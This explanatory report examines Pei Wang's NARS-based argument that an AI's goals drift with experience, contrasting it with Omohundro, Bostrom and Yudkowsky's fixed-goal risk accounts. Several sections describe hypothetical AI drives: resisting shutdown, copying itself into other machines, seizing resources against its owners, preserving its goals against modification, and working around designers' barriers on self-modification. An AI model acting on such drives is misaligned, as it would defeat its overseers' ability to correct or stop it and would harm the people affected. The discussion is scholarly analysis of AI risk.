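# Pei Wang's argument that AI goals change with experience, and what it means for fixed-goal accounts of AI risk

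## Fixed-goal accounts of AI and Wang's starting assumption

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which he hopes to develop into a general-purpose "thinking machine". He argues that the goals people build into such a system will not determine how it behaves, because the goals it acts on change as it gains experience. His view conflicts with a line of thought about the dangers of advanced AI that Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed between 2008 and 2012. Their claims differ, but each works out what follows if an agent's final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake, stays the same. This report calls such predictions fixed-goal analysis.

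Everyone in the dispute is discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can take on many kinds of problems, including ones its programmers never foresaw. They disagree about what such a system would have to be like.

### From one goal to several drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He deliberately defined an intelligent system broadly, as any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built with neural networks, theorem provers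 or genetic algorithms.

The derivation begins with self-improvement. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware, and such changes are unusually useful because a more efficient algorithm improves performance on every later occasion. Mistakes can also have lasting effects. If a modification happened to shift the system's goals, the system would act badly from then on by the standard of its present goals. It therefore has reason to study its own workings before altering them, and to get clear about what its goals are. Designers may have left the goals implicit in an algorithm, but later versions of the system will modify themselves too, so the present version should state its goals explicitly if those modifications are to serve them. Omohundro doubted that designers could block the process. If they put a barrier around the system's machine code, or even made the system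 averse to changing it, the system could build a proxy to run the improved computation, or add a new layer of software on top and improve that.

The explicit statement he had in mind is a utility function, a rule that assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent needs one as soon as its goals compete. Suppose the owner of the chess robot wants it to play checkers as well, and values a win at 2 for chess and 1 for checkers. If the robot has a 30 percent chance of winning at chess and an 80 percent chance at checkers, the expected utilities are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it should play checkers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its utility. A rational agent in the economist's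 sense picks the action with the largest sum.

Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that even a system built along quite different lines would end up as an agent of this sort. As he stated it, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, or it can be exploited and lose resources while gaining nothing by its own standards. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle and never be better off. Markets and natural selection act only against flaws that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A system that inspects its own design can look for all of them, and Omohundro expected it to repair those it found, as long as the repair did not take too many resources. His later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), similarly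 allows for limited resources. In it, a powerful system comes close to the best behaviour possible with the resources it has, and becomes more rational as they grow.

The drive to protect the utility function arises because a system evaluates any proposed change to that function with the one it has now. A robot that values only chess wins will reject a change that would make it value only checkers, because it forecasts fewer chess wins. Omohundro's own example was an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to pursue. He allowed for exceptions but thought them all unusual. One is a utility function that refers to its own stored value. Another is a function that takes up so much memory that it is worth deleting the parts unlikely to matter. He was most interested in an exception from game theory, in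 which an agent might visibly give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, in order to deter attackers.

A chess-playing robot would protect itself even without a separate goal of self-preservation. It can't win more games once it is switched off, so being switched off scores very low on its utility function. It would also try to acquire resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. A utility function that counts only chess wins gives no weight to the people who lose out when the robot takes those resources.

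Omohundro called all the tendencies on this list drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He closed the paper by discussing how designers might use his analysis to build systems with good effects.

### Convergent means and stable ends

Bostrom (2012), a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the idea a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He remarked that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is useful.

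The paper presents two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some of an agent's behavior can be predicted even without knowing its final goal. Bostrom held that certain instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Because more intelligent agents are more likely to notice that these means are useful, he worked mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means and ends far better than any human.

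Staying in existence is one such means. Another is keeping one's final goals intact, which Bostrom thought was in a sense more fundamental. An agent is more likely to act for its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. Software can copy itself or move to another body, so losing a particular machine may matter little if something with the same goals carries on. Bostrom restricted the argument to final goals. An intelligent agent will "routinely want to change" its subgoals as it learns. Like Omohundro, he listed exceptions, including an agent that takes on a new final goal so that others can trust its promises, and an agent whose final goals include a wish to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

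Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, had a more practical interest in stability. He wanted to know how to build an AI whose goals would stay as its makers intended. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the verification of computer chips as his model. Engineers combine human insight with algorithms to prove a chip correct, because neither is enough alone. He suggested that an AI with both abilities could invent large changes to its own code and check each step with extreme reliability, so that it "might remain knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications.

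In his essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wanted techniques strong enough to guarantee that an AI's values would survive a billion modifications in sequence. By default, he expected a much worse outcome, in which researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it became clever enough to guarantee its own changes, and then they would freeze without anybody having chosen them. The values therefore end up fixed in both cases.

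### Intelligence under insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang disagrees at an earlier step, about what kind of system should be called AGI. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) is a written debate about AGI safety between Wang and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. In it, Wang defined intelligence as "the ability to adapt to the environment under insufficient knowledge and resources". He calls the second half of this definition the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR. A system that satisfies AIKR can still be rational, but only in the relative sense that it makes the best use it can of the knowledge and resources it has.

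The assumption is stricter than the truism that every machine has limits. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang drew four requirements from it, and NARS, a reasoning program, shows the trade-offs of meeting each one. NARS stores what it has learned as statements in a formal language (for example, "bird → animal" means that birds are a kind of animal) and derives new statements from old ones by rules of inference.

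The system must work with constant processing capacity, so it gets no extra memory or processors for harder problems. NARS gives each item in its memory a priority and deletes the lowest-priority items when the memory is full. The system must also work in real time. New tasks arrive while old ones are still running, and an answer that comes too late may be useless, so NARS cannot follow each line of reasoning to its end. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may replace it with a better one later.

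The system must also be open to unexpected tasks. Users may give NARS any task they can express in its language, including problems that its knowledge does not cover and for which nobody has written a procedure. The program builds its response step by step from beliefs it selects along the way, and the selection depends partly on chance and partly on the system's history. Wang accepts that its path through a problem is therefore "neither fully predictable in advance nor fully repeatable afterwards" for someone who knows only the task.

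Finally, the system must learn from experience, which for Wang means that no belief about the world is ever safe from revision. This is the sense of "non-axiomatic": an axiom is a statement that later evidence cannot overturn, and NARS treats none of its empirical beliefs that way. Each belief carries two numbers. If *w* is the total amount of evidence bearing on a statement and *w*⁺ the part in its favour, then

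frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1).

A belief with four pieces of evidence, three of them favourable, has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. One more unfavourable case lowers the frequency to 0.6 but raises the confidence to about 0.83, because the belief now rests on more evidence. Confidence rises as evidence accumulates but never reaches 1, so a new observation can always change the belief. NARS also reasons about what to do, using these uncertain beliefs to derive new goals from existing ones, and Wang's case against fixed-goal analysis builds on this.

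On this view, a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do, not on how well it performs now. Wang has held this view for a long time. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 1993 technical report on version 2.2 of NARS, a 1995 doctoral dissertation on version 3.0, and a 2025 second edition of his book on the system's logic.

Wang applies this definition to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Doing this exactly would take unlimited computation, so no physical machine can run AIXI, though researchers build approximations. Many theorists regard AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence, but Wang told Muehlhauser that by his own definition "AIXI is not intelligent, since it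 doesn't obey AIKR". An agent that can consider everything before it acts never has to decide what to neglect, and Wang sees that decision as a large part of what intelligence is for. He added that NARS is not an approximation of AIXI, and that conclusions about one are hardly relevant to the other.

Muehlhauser did not think so much depended on the definition. He and his co-author Anna Salamon had defined "intelligence" as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to its preferences. That definition covers both AIXI and systems that work under Wang's assumption, so he believed his conclusions would apply to those systems too. Wang replied that a notion broad enough to include both may cover too many different designs to support any non-trivial conclusion.

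### From Memphis to Oxford

The two sides published in the same volume well before they argued. Omohundro gave his talk on 3 March 2008 at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Memphis. Wang edited the proceedings with Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin. They include Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Wang's own paper, "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?", which compares five ways of defining AI.

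The dialogue with Muehlhauser ran from 7 to 20 April 2012. Muehlhauser relied on Bostrom's paper, dated May 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, for the claim that a very broad range of agents, including Wang's kind, would share instrumental goals. Wang could not access the paper and guessed that Bostrom had "made additional assumptions". On 19 April Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's reason for goal preservation to him. Muehlhauser granted that an AGI's instrumental goals would adapt with experience, but held that an advanced AGI would have reason to preserve its final goals. Wang closed the exchange the next day without addressing this point, and suggested that each side analyse the disagreement in later publications.

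Wang published "Motivation Management in AGI Systems" in December 2012, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of the fifth AGI conference. Bostrom's institute hosted the conference at St Anne's College, Oxford, and Bostrom gave an invited lecture that dealt partly with the dynamics of AGI goal systems. Wang had read Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* by then, and in his paper he answers Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky by name. He grants that goals such as self-protection and resource acquisition are very likely to arise, but denies that they must come to dominate.

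## How NARS derives goals and lets them become independent

Wang bases this denial on how NARS gains and loses goals. His 2012 paper distinguishes original goals, which a designer or user gives the system, from derived goals, which the system produces from an existing goal and a belief about what leads to it. Once a derived goal is in memory, NARS processes it the same way as the goal it came from.

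### From a goal to an action

NARS works on tasks, which can be new information to absorb, questions to answer, or goals. A goal in NARS means a statement to make true. Wang, Li and Hammer describe the program's working cycle in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (2018). The program groups its tasks and beliefs into concepts, one for each term, such as "bird" or "door". In each cycle it picks a concept, then a task and a belief from that concept, and applies whatever inference rules fit the pair. It stores some of the results, adjusts its priorities and starts again. A single goal may need many cycles, with work on other tasks in between.

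When NARS turns to a goal, it first checks whether the goal already holds according to its beliefs. If not, it looks for an operation (an action it can carry out directly) that would achieve the goal. If it finds none, it looks for beliefs about what leads to the goal and reasons backwards from them to new candidate goals.

Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021) give a simple demonstration of goal derivation in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*. A NARS agent starts with one goal, to touch a finish line, and some background knowledge, including that it can jump to get past obstacles. When an obstacle blocks its path, the agent derives the goal of jumping over it, jumps, and carries on towards the line.

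In NARS, a candidate goal at first only adjusts an event's desire-value, which is a running record of the evidence that the event is desirable. The system doesn't act on the candidate immediately because, as Wang explains in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an action that serves one goal might ruin a more important one. If the desire-value becomes high enough, and the system believes there is a way to bring the event about, NARS creates a new goal and pursues it alongside its parent. In his lecture notes, *NARS as an AGI*, Wang identifies this as the point where the program needs a yes-or-no decision, although it uses graded values everywhere else.

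### Priority and forgetting

A goal's priority is separate from its desire-value. Priority determines how much processing time the goal currently gets. NARS selects tasks at random, favoring those with higher priority, so it still occasionally processes low-priority tasks.

A task's priority falls over time. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) give every task a durability between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the task's priority by its durability after each fixed period. With a durability of 0.9, a priority of 0.8 falls to 0.72 after one period and to about 0.65 after two. Progress on a task lowers its priority further, but in *A General Theory of Intelligence* even a "solved" task keeps some processing time in case the system finds a better solution.

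Original goals fade in this way too, and NARS may delete them to free memory. Hahm and colleagues accept that a NARS that runs for a very long time may stop desiring its original goals, and suggest that users could re-enter them from time to time.

A derived goal usually starts with a lower priority than its parent. Hammer and Lofthouse's *OpenNARS for Applications* describes ONA, a version of NARS that calculates the new goal's priority by multiplying the parent's priority by several other factors, which lowers it. OpenNARS 3.1.0 also bases the starting priority on the priorities of the parent goal and the belief used in the derivation. But if it derives the same goal again, it merges the two copies and gives the result a priority at least as high as either. A goal that many lines of reasoning lead to can therefore gain a higher priority than the goals it came from.

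### Adding up the reasons for a goal

A desire-value consists of a frequency and a confidence, and NARS calculates it with the formulas it uses for the truth-value of a belief:

*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*),

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. The evidence concerns a particular statement. NARS theory uses the letter D for the desired state, a summary of everything the system currently wants, and defines the desire-value of an event S as the truth-value of "S implies D". D is only a device for the definition, and the program does not store it as a belief.

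This definition turns the choice of means into ordinary deduction. If A leads to C, and C implies D, then A implies D. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, gives the formula that ONA uses for this step:

*f* = *f*₁ · *f*₂  and  *c* = *f*₁ · *f*₂ · *c*₁ · *c*₂.

Here *f*₁ and *c*₁ belong to the belief that A leads to C, and *f*₂ and *c*₂ to the goal C. To compare the result with a threshold, the program reduces it to one number, the expected desirability:

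*d* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5.

An event with no evidence scores 0.5. The score approaches 1 only when there is a lot of evidence and nearly all of it is favourable.

The following example is constructed to show the arithmetic and does not come from a run of NARS. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The system has a goal C1 with desire-value (1.0, 0.9), and it believes, with truth-value (0.9, 0.9), that A leads to C1. For A this gives

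*f* = 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9,
*c* = 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,
*d* = 0.729 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.792.

This is just under the threshold, so the system does not pursue A.

Now suppose the system has another goal, C2, and a belief that A leads to C2, with the same values as before but based on separate evidence. NARS has a revision rule that pools the evidence from two sources if they do not share any. A confidence of 0.729 corresponds to 0.729 / (1 − 0.729) = 2.69 units of evidence, so pooling two such amounts gives 5.38 units and a confidence of 5.38 / 6.38 = 0.843. The frequency is still 0.9, so *d* rises to 0.837 and the system starts to pursue A, which it would not have done for C1 or C2 alone.

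### When a goal outlives its reasons

Suppose C1 disappears, because NARS has forgotten it or a user no longer wants it. If NARS subtracted the 2.69 units of evidence that C1 contributed to A's desire-value, that value would return to 0.792 and NARS would give up A. The 2020 design by Wang and colleagues has no step that does this. It keeps both the merged desire-value and the separate ones from before the merger, and it deletes an entry only when the table is full and that entry has the lowest priority. A's desire-value therefore stays at 0.837, even if C2 also disappears and both of the goals that justified it are gone.

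Some versions of NARS reduce the weight of old evidence, which limits how long A can last. When Hammer's version combines two events from different times, it multiplies the confidence of one of them by β^|Δt|, where Δt is the time between them and β is a setting below 1. *NARS implementation in MeTTa* (Isaev, 2024) instead uses the smaller of 1 and 1/|Δt| as the factor. The settings file of *NARS Python*, another implementation, includes a decay value of 0.95 for desires. If A's confidence fell by 5 percent at each time step without new support, it would be 0.723 after three steps. A's expected desirability would then be 0.789, low enough for the system to drop it.

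But these discounts depend only on the age of the evidence, so A would fade just as quickly if C1 were still active. A derived goal can last despite such a discount if it keeps receiving new support, which need not come from the goal it was originally derived from.

Wang compares this with what the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1937 called the "functional autonomy of motives", in which people come to value for its own sake something they first did as a means to something else. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives art, music and games as examples. Whatever purpose they once served, people now take them up for fun. Wang's own term, goal alienation, covers the whole process, including cases where the derived goal ends up working against its parent. The derived goal then no longer serves its parent, and only the system's history connects the two.

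Wang gives two main reasons for letting derived goals become independent. Recording every derivation, and checking it whenever the system considers a goal, would take more time and memory than a system with insufficient resources can spare. A derived goal may also be worth keeping after its parent goal is gone, because it may still serve other goals or the parent may return. With insufficient knowledge, the system cannot be sure that the derived goal has lost its value.

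The argument from limited resources does not rule out every link between parent and child goals. Hammer and Lofthouse's program labels each event with the inputs that its evidence came from, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A designer could use such labels to withdraw some of C1's support for A. The correction would be incomplete because, as Hahm and colleagues note, NARS keeps a limited record of a derived goal's origins. How far a derived goal drifts from its parent therefore depends partly on the designers' choices.

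### Four properties of goals

Wang contrasts NARS with an ordinary computer program, whose goal is in effect to reach a final state that its programmer chose in advance. When the program gets there, it stops. He holds that goals in an AGI system will instead be persistent, mutually restricting, variable and spontaneous.

Many goals are persistent because the system can never finish with them. A system with the goal of protecting itself has to keep doing so, even if it is safe now. NARS usually stops working on a task because the task's priority has fallen too low.

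Achieving one goal can make another harder to achieve. Wang says that analysing the top-level goals is usually enough in conventional software, because every subgoal exists to serve one of them and lasts no longer than that goal. NARS derives its goals from beliefs that may be false, so a derived goal may turn out to be irrelevant to its parent goal or even contradict it. Even goals that are compatible in principle compete for processing time.

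Hahm and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a simulated car. Its NARS controller can drive and brake, and has two original goals: to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. The goals are compatible until a pedestrian appears in the road. The controller then derives reasons to brake and reasons not to drive, which together favour braking.

The small obstacle and car demonstrations show NARS deriving goals in response to a new situation, but they do not follow its goals over a long period. Hammer tested ONA on more demanding tasks, comparing it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in Space Invaders, Pong and a grid world with a robot. The two did about equally well on tasks where the current state and action were enough to predict the next state, and ONA did better where they were not. These tests measured task performance, so they also do not show what would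 happen to a system's goals over a lifetime.

Wang calls goals variable because the environment changes, the system's own needs change (as when a robot's battery runs down), and new derived goals keep appearing. Because the system's resources are limited, only a few goals influence its choice of action at any one time. Wang calls these the effective goals, and he thinks predictions of the system's behaviour should be based on them. A dormant goal may matter more over the system's lifetime but have no influence on what it does next.

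Wang also says that the whole set of goals never settles into a stable state and may never be exactly the same twice. But in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he says that in the long run a system may develop a fairly stable set of long-term goals, which becomes part of its "personality". Both claims could be true, since a person's goals can differ from day to day while their character changes slowly. A system whose long-term goals settled would be much easier to predict than one whose goals kept drifting, but the design alone does not determine which will happen.

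Finally, some goals are spontaneous, meaning they owe more to the system's experience than to its design. Wang grants that every derived goal can be traced back to original goals people supplied, but each step in deriving it also depended on beliefs the system had learned. After enough steps, particularly if no teacher controlled what the system learned, some of its goals "cannot be fairly attributed to anyone but the system itself". The system becomes more autonomous as it gains experience, since more of its behaviour serves these goals.

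### Reasons against a goal

The car needed reasons not to drive as well as reasons to brake. The deduction rule in the worked example has trouble supplying reasons of this kind. Suppose the system has a third goal, C3, with desire-value (1.0, 0.9), and learns that A always prevents it. In the logic of NARS, "A leads to the absence of C3" is equivalent to the negation of "A leads to C3", so the system in effect believes that A leads to C3 with truth-value (0, 0.9). The rule then gives

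*f* = 0 × 1.0 = 0,
*c* = 0 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.

Zero confidence means no evidence, so under this rule the certainty that A will prevent C3 leaves A's desire-value unchanged, and the system goes on pursuing A. A less extreme belief has more effect. If A led to C3 half the time, the rule would produce (0.5, 0.405), and pooling this with the earlier evidence would lower *d* from 0.837 to 0.805.

Bowen Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, reports that some earlier work on NARS used the simpler formula *c* = *c*₁ · *c*₂ for confidence. Under that formula, the belief about C3 would count heavily against A. If the system used the formula for all three derivations, *d* would fall to about 0.59.

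Xu, who is also at Temple University, keeps the deduction formula in his July 2026 paper but changes how NARS represents avoidance. He begins with a paradox in which a system has learned that pressing a button is usually followed by no pain (frequency 0.9), but that pressing it while a light is on is often followed by pain (frequency 0.7). Both beliefs have a confidence of 0.99. The system should not press the button when the light is on, and has no need to press it at other times. By a common convention, however, NARS represents "avoid pain" as a goal to bring about the absence of pain. Pressing is usually followed by the absence of pain, so the system derives pressing as a means to its goal. It may press even when the light is on, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7.

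Xu traces the paradox to a confusion between avoiding an event and pursuing its absence. He introduces the anti-goal, an event the system should avoid, and measures how undesirable it is by the truth-value of "S implies not-D". If A leads to an anti-goal, A also becomes an anti-goal, by the same deduction formula as before. An anti-goal provides evidence against pursuing the event.

He also adds an operation for prevention. A system may conclude that pressing prevents pain only if it has evidence that pain is absent when it presses and present when it doesn't. If an event is a goal, preventing it is an anti-goal. This closes the gap in the example, because a belief that A prevents C3 now counts against A.

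Xu tested the idea in a minimal program, with four cases of 160 working cycles each. In the first 80 cycles of each case, the program chose at random whether to press, and in the last 80 it acted on what it had derived.

| What happens when the light is on | Given to the system | What it derived | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Food is a goal | Pressing is a goal | Pressed |
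| Pressing brings pain | Pain is an anti-goal | Pressing is an anti-goal | Did not press |
| Pain follows unless it presses | Pain is an anti-goal | Pressing is a goal | Pressed |
| Food follows unless it presses | Food is a goal | Pressing is an anti-goal | Did not press |

Xu scored each occurrence of food as +1 and each of pain as −1. After the random phase, the score kept rising in both food cases and nearly stopped falling in both pain cases. The program had derived the right action in all four. Xu gave it a single goal or anti-goal in each case and left aside how a system acquires its motivations. The cases therefore test whether the program can derive a suitable action from a given motivation, not whether a derived goal would outlast or come to conflict with the goal it came from.

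## What Wang concludes about drives, stable goals and safety

Wang never numbered the steps of his case against fixed-goal analysis, but they fit this order:

1. A general-purpose AI has insufficient knowledge, so its beliefs about what leads to what may be false.
2. It derives new goals from these beliefs and the goals it already has. A derived goal may therefore fail to help the goal it came from, or may work against it.
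3. It has too few resources to record every derivation and check it again later, so a derived goal can stay in force after the reason for it has gone.
4. What the system does at a given moment depends on its effective goals, which may not include any of its original goals.
5. The original goals therefore do not settle how the system will behave.

Premises 1 and 2 apply to any system that plans in a world it does not fully know, including the agents Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. On their own, they lead only to correctable mistakes, because a system that still has its original goal can notice that a subgoal isn't helping and drop it.

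Only part of Premise 3 applies to every finite system. No such system can recheck everything, but its designer decides what it keeps. It could store the origins of its hundred most active goals and review those. The same is true of Premise 4. Every finite system attends to only a few goals at once, but it is a design choice in NARS that the original goals compete for attention on the same terms as the rest and fade if they lose. Another designer could exempt them from fading and have the system consult them before any major action. Wang and Hammer object in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015) that a system with limited resources cannot always check its actions against a "super goal". Such a system could still check the actions that matter most.

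Which premises Wang needs depends on how strongly his conclusion is read. If it means only that original goals are not enough to predict behaviour, premise 1 is sufficient and nobody in the dispute disagrees. In his dialogue with Wang, Muehlhauser accepted that behaviour also depends on knowledge and resources, though he thought that more of both would make the outcome easier to predict. For example, he was fairly confident that a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish Super Mario Bros in half an hour would succeed. Wang makes a stronger claim in his 2012 paper, which calls the original goals important but denies that they are "the dominating factor" in AI's effect on society. He needs premises 3 and 4 for that claim, so his case is better for NARS and similar systems than for AGI in general.

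### Yudkowsky and provable stability

Wang objects to Yudkowsky's idea that an AI might stay knowably stable through many self-modifications. He argues that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could accurately know the consequences of its actions, and that an intelligent system's goals inevitably change as its experience grows.

The objection about consequences does not rule out the kind of proof Yudkowsky had in mind. He modeled it on the verification of computer chips, where engineers can prove that a circuit meets its specification without knowing what anyone will use it for. A proof that a rewrite does not change an AI's goals would likewise be about code, so it would not require knowledge of the outside world.

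The objection about experience is more serious. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the core program of NARS never changes during the system's life. Its goals, however, are in its memory, which changes all the time. Even if Yudkowsky verified every line of the core, the goals would still drift as the system learned. His hope therefore depends on a design whose final goals stay the same as it learns about the world. Wang thinks no intelligent system could work like that, but the example of NARS alone does not prove it.

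Wang adds that such change need not be bad, since human nature developed from animal nature and then diverged from it. People are glad of that result, but they judge it by the values they have now, whereas an AI's designers would judge its new goals by values the AI no longer held.

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang raised two problems that would remain even if the goals stayed fixed. People seldom agree on anything, so it is unclear who would specify the goals. A system with good goals can also do damage in a novel situation through ignorance. Muehlhauser conceded that "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an AI that reliably benefits humanity, "looks impossible right now". He still wanted research on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

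### Omohundro and the restraint of other goals

Wang concedes more to Omohundro, since he expects the drives to arise, but he calls this "only half of the story". A system that seeks resources also has other goals, and it need not sacrifice them to get resources. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued without regard for their other goals. Wang's solution, for people and machines alike, is to stop such a goal from becoming dominant rather than to stop it from forming.

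This is close to Omohundro's view. He describes drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and keeping a goal from dominating is one way to counteract them. But Omohundro expected trouble unless designers took great care, whereas Wang expects a system's other goals to provide much of the restraint by default.

Resources are a hard case for Wang because they help with almost every goal. When many goals compete, most of them are reasons to acquire more. The arithmetic of NARS makes this visible. In the earlier worked example, goal A scored 0.792 with one supporting goal, just short of the threshold of 0.8, and 0.837 with two. Now let A be "get more computing power", and suppose that ten goals support it, each with separate evidence of the same strength. The pooled evidence is 26.9 units, which gives

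*c* = 26.9 / 27.9 = 0.964,
*d* = 0.964 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.886.

Suppose one further goal counts against A just as strongly, because taking the computing power would harm its owners. The frequency falls to 24.2 / 29.6 = 0.82 and *d* to 0.81, so the system still pursues A. With only two supporting goals, the same opposing goal would lower *d* to 0.59. These numbers are invented. A designer or teacher could give the opposing goal far more weight, but that would be explicit counteraction, as Omohundro recommended.

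Competition between goals does restrain resource-seeking in another way. Gathering resources takes time away from using them, so a system with urgent goals may often stop once it has enough. This protects the system's other goals, but protects people only if some of those goals are about people.

In *Safe Baby AGI*, a short paper on AGI safety, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) give more specific reasons why an AI might show restraint. An AI "juggling many mutually constraining goals" might be too busy to move against humanity, or might regard people as valuable partners. An attempt to dominate the Earth could also fail and destroy the AI, and the AI could not rule out that a stronger one was lying in wait. These are good reasons for a weak system to behave, but they become less convincing as the system grows stronger, because it has less to fear from failure and less to gain from partners.

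### Bostrom and convergence through experience

Wang accepts that an AGI will probably generate intermediary goals of the kind Bostrom lists, but he sees too little reason to believe that these goals "will converge, independent of the system's experience". He traces the mistake to Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence would be more likely to achieve its final goals. He argues that a system with more computing power and experience than any human would still not be omniscient, so it could never achieve all its goals.

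But Bostrom claimed only that certain means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". An agent can notice that they are useful without being omniscient. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. It even explains intelligence as effective problem-solving "given limited knowledge and resources", and cites Wang for the phrase. Wang largely accepts the orthogonality thesis. He calls intelligence "morally neutral" and says designers can implant any goals at the start.

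Wang is right that a NARS system has to learn that resources are useful before it can derive the goal of getting them, but very different experiences could teach it this. A system that translates documents and one that runs a greenhouse will both run short of processing time, power or money and find that having more helps. Their experience would therefore make their goals converge. To prevent that, a teacher would have to keep them away from shortages or teach them other ways to respond.

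The fact that goals change doesn't help Wang here either. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, so a system that changed its final goal would usually still have a use for resources. Such changes make a system's final goals harder to predict, but they affect predictions about its instrumental goals much less.

### One utility function for the whole system

Wang grants that "from a pure mathematical point of view" a set of competing goals can be treated as a single goal, much as physicists add several forces into one resultant. A defender of fixed-goal analysis might therefore argue that the set is just a complicated utility function. But Wang says that the resultant changes from moment to moment, and that designing or analysing a system in those terms would be very difficult, if not impossible. So he advises against building AGI in frameworks that assume a single goal, such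 as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward.

Wang and Hammer develop this into a criticism of decision theory and reinforcement learning. They say both make four assumptions: the task is to choose the best of a given set of actions, beliefs about each action form a probability distribution over the states it may lead to, one value function scores those states, and the system has the resources to do the computation. In their view, an AGI cannot count on any of these. It often has to compose an action before it can consider it, and its beliefs may be incomplete or contradict each other. Its goals change and may not be measurable on a common scale, and the time available varies from problem to problem.

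NARS therefore considers one possible goal at a time and decides whether to pursue it. In the special case where the system has a full list of actions and may take only one, evidence for each action counts as evidence against the others, and NARS picks the same action as the traditional model.

NARS has something like a single standard in D, the desired state used to define its desire-values. But D represents the system's current goals, so it changes whenever they do.

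How well this answers the objection depends on whether the utility function is part of a system's design or a description of its behavior. Wang and Hammer give good reasons not to build an AGI around one. But Omohundro's argument also covers systems built without one, because he held that a system of any design must behave as if it had a utility function or be open to exploitation. The useful part of Wang's reply is that the resultant keeps changing. One can always write a function that fits a system's past behavior, but fixed-goal analysis works only if the function also fits its future behavior.

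### Whether derived goals have to conflict

*[link] Pei Wang*, an October 2012 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, quoted the conclusions of the 2012 paper. Wang says there that derived goals may be logically inconsistent with the original ones. One reader could not tell whether he meant that every feasible method of deriving goals produces inconsistencies or that inconsistency is desirable.

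Wang had already addressed both possibilities in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. A designer could let a system derive only those goals that it can prove consistent with its original ones, but Wang says such a system would be "without any intelligence", like a conventional computer that does only what its users literally ask. He also sees benefits in letting derived goals become independent of the original ones. He notes that many high achievers in science, sport and business enjoy the activity for its own sake rather than as a way to become rich or famous.

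Wang's answer on necessity is sound but incomplete. A system that had to prove each new goal consistent could hardly act in an unfamiliar situation, where proofs are not available. But a system that acts without proof need not accept every conflict that arises. It could derive a goal from an uncertain belief, watch what happens, and give the goal up if it harms the original one. Wang says that NARS already rewards coherent goals and penalises deviating ones. He has shown that some conflict is unavoidable, but not how much. The benefits he describes are also mixed, since the same process can lead one person to love mathematics and another to love money.

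### Education in place of design

If a system's goals depend on its experience, the way to influence them is to influence that experience. Wang calls this education, and concludes that people cannot design a friendly AI but have to teach an AI to be friendly.

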